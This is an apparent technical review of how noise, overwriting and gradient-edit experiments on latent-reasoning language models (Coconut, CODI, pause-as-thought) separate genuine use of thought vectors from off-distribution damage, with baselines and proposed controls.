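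An unusual vector isn't always harmful. If the next computation multiplies a state $h$ by a matrix $W$, a change $v$ with $Wv=0$ has no effect, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless and contrast them with pernicious ones, which activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. These pathways can even produce the answer the tester predicted. Anyone who objects that a disruption was off-distribution therefore also needs some sign that it did damage.

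### Signs of damage

The clearest sign that an intervention did damage beyond removing the latent reasoning is a score below that of a model that answers directly. With Cui and colleagues' noise, the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 34.09% to 3.79% on GSM8K. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's direct-answer model scored 16.8%. If that is the right baseline, about 13 of the 30 points lost came from damage.

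If the floor is the 7.7% accuracy that Aswal and colleagues measured without thoughts, damage accounts for only about 4 points of the drop. With sampling error, the range is roughly 2 to 6 points, so the noisy score is below this floor too.

But a score above the floor doesn't rule out damage. A disruption could lower CODI's accuracy on Llama from 56% to 40% just by making it write gibberish on some problems, without removing any information from the others.

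On a task with two options, the guessing rate is a second baseline for judging a drop in accuracy. Under noise, CoLaR on GPT-2 got 46.80% on ProsQA, or 234 of 500 puzzles. Guessing would give 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so the score is as expected from a model that still picks one of the two options but has lost the information it needs to pick correctly. A score near zero suggests that the model isn't choosing between the options at all. Plain GPT-2 got 2.4% on ProsQA in Aswal and colleagues' tests, presumably because nobody had trained it to answer that way.

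### The comparison with written reasoning

Cui and colleagues found that the latent models kept some of their accuracy under noise, while Llama's accuracy with written reasoning fell to 0.03% on GSM8K and 0.40% on ProsQA. They conclude that latent reasoning allows shortcuts that written reasoning prevents.

But 0.40% of 500 puzzles is two puzzles. To choose between the options and get only two right, a model would have to work out the correct answer and avoid it 498 times. It is far more likely that the output was neither option. (The GSM8K score is odd as well, since 0.03% of 1,319 is less than one problem. It must be an average over several runs or a misprint.)

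The position of the noise probably explains the collapse. It went into the embedding of the token just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token. The noise is about 4,525 units long, so what the layers add hardly matters, and the output matrix produces a nearly random token. This would happen whether the model had followed its written steps or ignored them.

In the latent models, the noise went into a thought position, followed by a clean end marker. The model could attend to the question and compute its answer from a clean position.

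The noise may also have been stronger relative to the written tokens than to the thought vectors. Cui and colleagues report the average length of the thought vectors but not of the word embeddings. If a word embedding had a length of 1, the noise would be 4,525 times as long, compared with about 103 times for a thought vector.

The contrast therefore doesn't measure how much each model uses its reasoning. The evidence that latent models can answer directly doesn't depend on it, because it also comes from runs with no latent steps. A fair comparison would have to match three things:

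- The positions should have the same role. The tester could corrupt all the thought vectors in one model and all the tokens of the written steps in the other, leaving the question and the markers clean. Corrupting one written token isn't enough, because in the 600-employee problem the 180 appears both as the result of one step and as an input to a later one. Li and colleagues offer a partial match by dividing written reasoning into at most six steps and pairing the last token of each with a thought vector.
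- The noise should have the same relative strength, which means scaling it to the length of each embedding.
- The distance from the answer should be equal. Both models should read the same number of clean tokens, such as "The answer is:", between the last corrupted position and the first answer token.

The tester should also report how many outputs are valid answers. If most ProsQA outputs name neither option, the noise is too strong for the comparison to be useful.

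### Controls for damage

Replacing a vector with the average for its step and swapping vectors between problems with the same intermediate value are good controls because both keep the replacement close to the model's usual inputs.

A third control puts noise of the same relative length at a position unrelated to the solution, such as a comma in the question. Suppose noise in the thought vectors lowers accuracy from 56% to 27%, and the same noise at the comma lowers it to 50%. About 6 of the 29 points lost would then look like general damage. This estimate is rough, because an answer token that attends little to the comma will take in little of its noise. A neutral position that gets about as much attention as the thought positions is a better control.

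*Bypassing the Rationale* bases a measure for written reasoning on this kind of comparison. It replaces hidden states at the reasoning tokens and, separately, at matched control positions, then compares the losses in accuracy.

Random noise at the thought position can also be a control, if it is as large as the change being tested. Aswal and colleagues split each thought vector into an average for its step, an average for its problem and a remainder. In GPT-2 models with a latent loop, removing the remainder hurt arithmetic most and removing the step average hurt it least. Adding random noise as a control did no harm, but they scaled that noise to the length of the step average. According to their variance figures, the remainder is typically about 1.4 times as long as the step average in Coconut and 2.9 times as long in CODI. The control therefore doesn't establish that noise as large as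 the remainder would also be harmless.

### Models trained without the feedback loop

A more thorough control is to train another model without the feature being tested. Aswal and colleagues used two such models in their June 2026 paper. One is pause-as-thought, the placeholder model, which lacks the feedback loop. The other is mixed-stages Coconut, which keeps the loop but draws training examples from other stages with a probability of 0.3. They also ran plain and written-reasoning models with thought positions forced into the input.

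These are their GSM8K accuracies in per cent, before and after removing the thought positions:

| Model | GPT-2, intact | GPT-2, removed | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause-as-thought | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

On Llama, removing the latent steps cost Coconut and CODI 21.1 points each, but it also lowered pause-as-thought's accuracy by 22.9 points, so the losses don't establish that Coconut and CODI need their thought vectors. Pause-as-thought's placeholders carried no information about any particular problem, so removing them took away only positions to compute in and a familiar format. Its remaining accuracy of 3.9% is lower than the 7.7% that plain Llama gets without training on the task, which suggests that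 the format mattered a lot. Removing the latent steps can therefore damage a model in other ways, which makes the resulting accuracy a poor floor for comparison.

On GPT-2, by contrast, Coconut lost 28.0 points and the pause-as-thought control lost only 5.0, so the missing positions alone are unlikely to explain Coconut's drop.

### Patterns that the controls share

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the patterns researchers had read as signs of latent reasoning depend on the feedback loop. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut seems to search several branches at once and then settle on the right one. To measure this, researchers stop the model after $k$ thoughts, make it continue in text with "Every", and record the probabilities of the categories it could name next. As $k$ increases, categories that lead to the answer should get more of the probability.

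Coconut showed this pattern, but so did pause-as-thought, which has no loop. The mixed-stages model, which has the loop, showed the reverse pattern on GPT-2. The training schedule therefore seems to matter more than the loop. The evidence covers only short searches, since only 26 of the 500 puzzles had at least two candidates to compare at the fifth link, and only three did at the sixth.

On arithmetic, CODI alternates between positions that decode to intermediate results and positions that don't. Similar alternation appeared in both Coconut models and in the GPT-2 model trained only on written steps. With Llama, the alternation disappeared from CODI too, but CODI's accuracy still fell 21 points when Aswal and colleagues removed its latent thoughts.

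Attention is no more reliable as evidence that thought vectors matter. In ProsQA, plain GPT-2 and the written-reasoning model put a large share of their attention on the forced thought positions, though neither was trained with any. A tester who sees a model attending to its thought vectors therefore needs to check whether a model trained without them does the same.

### Use as a matter of degree

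Instead of sorting thought vectors into used and unused, Aswal and colleagues ask how much they affect the answer and in which directions. To find those directions, they computed how a small change to each thought vector would change the loss on the correct answer. They kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the energy in these gradients. For Coconut on GPT-2 this left about 12 of 768 dimensions on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the edit is

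$$z'=z+(\alpha-1)BB^{\top}z.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the part of the vector in those directions, and values above 1 amplify that part by up to 100 times. The control edited the same number of random directions.

On arithmetic, removing the gradient directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random directions had almost no effect, which is hard to explain as general damage. Amplification was much less specific, since amplifying gradient directions and amplifying random ones changed similar numbers of answers.

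ProsQA gave the opposite result. Removal didn't affect accuracy, but in Coconut and pause-as-thought, strongly amplifying the gradient directions changed more answers than amplifying random ones. Edit size can't explain this in Coconut, because the gradient edit is the smaller one. The gradient directions hold only 2.6% of the vector's length, while 12 random directions would hold about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 12%. At $\alpha=100$, the gradient edit therefore moves the vector by 2.6 times its length and the random edit by about 12 times. In pause-as-thought, the gradient edit is larger, at 35 times the length against 14, so size may well be the reason there.

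This supports the claim that influence comes in degrees. But moving a vector by 2.6 times its length takes it far outside its normal range, so the ProsQA result shows only that the vector *can* influence the answer, not that it normally does. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can push a model off-distribution, and they suspect this happened in Llama's pause-as-thought model, whose answers hardly changed until $\alpha$ reached 100.

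They also propose that influential vectors change more from step to step. That fits GPT-2, where the ProsQA vectors mostly stay the same and the arithmetic vectors change, but not Llama, where Coconut's arithmetic vectors barely change and removing them still lowers accuracy by 21 points.

### Edits that raise accuracy

If damage can explain a fall in accuracy, a rise might seem to be better evidence that the model uses its vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, also from June 2026, tests five small edits on Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several are designed to turn a thought vector while keeping its length about the same. One turns the second vector towards the final thought vector of a similar training problem. Another moves it along the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely:

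$$z_2'=z_2-\eta\lVert z_2\rVert\frac{\nabla\mathcal L}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert}$$

With $\eta$ set to 0.2, the step is a fifth as long as the vector. The paper reports that every edit improved every model by 0.4 to 1.8 points on three arithmetic benchmarks.

The largest improvement was on GSM8K, where the gradient edit raised Coconut on Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 problems. In a separate intervention test, the same kind of edit changed 24.1% of answers, which would be 318 of 1,319. A net gain of 24 is statistically significant at the 5% level only if at most about 150 problems switched between right and wrong. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or how many problems switched.

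Every result was positive, which is striking because chance alone should have produced some losses. Selection could account for part of the gain on Qwen. The paper says the edit strengths were chosen on a held-out validation set, but the validation accuracies for this model match the reported GSM8K accuracies in all six cases, including the baseline. The same strengths were used for the other models and benchmarks, so selection is a less likely explanation for the gains there.

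A real improvement would show that the answer responds to the vector, and it would be hard to attribute to damage, but it wouldn't show that the original vector held part of the solution. The gradient edit changes the vector in whatever way makes the correct answer more likely, and such a change might exist even for a placeholder that normally doesn't affect the answer. If the gradient was computed using the test problem's own answer, the edit would also give the model a hint.

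How strongly an edit can steer the model is a poor measure of how much the model normally relies on its vectors. In the paper, removing all the thought vectors changed 10.7% of answers, less than half as many as the gradient edit to a single vector changed.

One useful control, which the paper doesn't report, would turn the same vector by the same angle in a random direction. Another would apply the gradient edit to a placeholder in pause-as-thought. If accuracy rises as much with the placeholder, we can infer little about latent reasoning from the gain.

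### What damage cannot easily explain

There is still a good argument for noise and overwriting tests. Li and colleagues found similar step-by-step patterns with several quite different replacements, including zeros and averages. If each replacement broke the model in its own way, we would have no reason to expect the same steps to stand out.

In their test, the model recomputes every step after the overwritten vector, so overwriting an earlier vector can disrupt more of the computation. If general damage spreading this way caused the drop in accuracy, the drop should be largest at the first step and shrink at each later one. But several of their models were most sensitive at the middle steps.

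This defence is limited because the evidence of agreement covers only CODI on Llama. The middle steps could also stand out because the answer tokens attend to them more, so damage to those steps would affect the answer more.

A second argument is that noise of this strength doesn't always stop a model from answering. Cui and colleagues found that Coconut and CODI on Llama kept at least 99% accuracy on ProsQA under the same noise that lowered their accuracy on GSM8K by 16 and 28 points. But Aswal and colleagues found that their Coconut and CODI models attended little to the thought positions on ProsQA, while the GPT-2 versions attended to them considerably on arithmetic. Noise in a position has little effect on an answer token that hardly attends to it.

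The step-average results are harder to explain as general damage to the model. Accuracy in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's two Llama models fell to within a point of the direct-answer floor, and we have no reason to expect general damage to leave it at that level.

One could test the two explanations against each other by comparing problems that have one intermediate value with problems that have two. In Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model, the third vector holds the first intermediate value and the fifth holds the second. If accuracy falls because the replacement removes a stored value, replacing the third vector with a step average should lower accuracy on both sets of problems, while replacing the fifth should lower it only on problems with two values. If replacing the fifth vector simply disrupts the model, accuracy should also fall on problems with one value.
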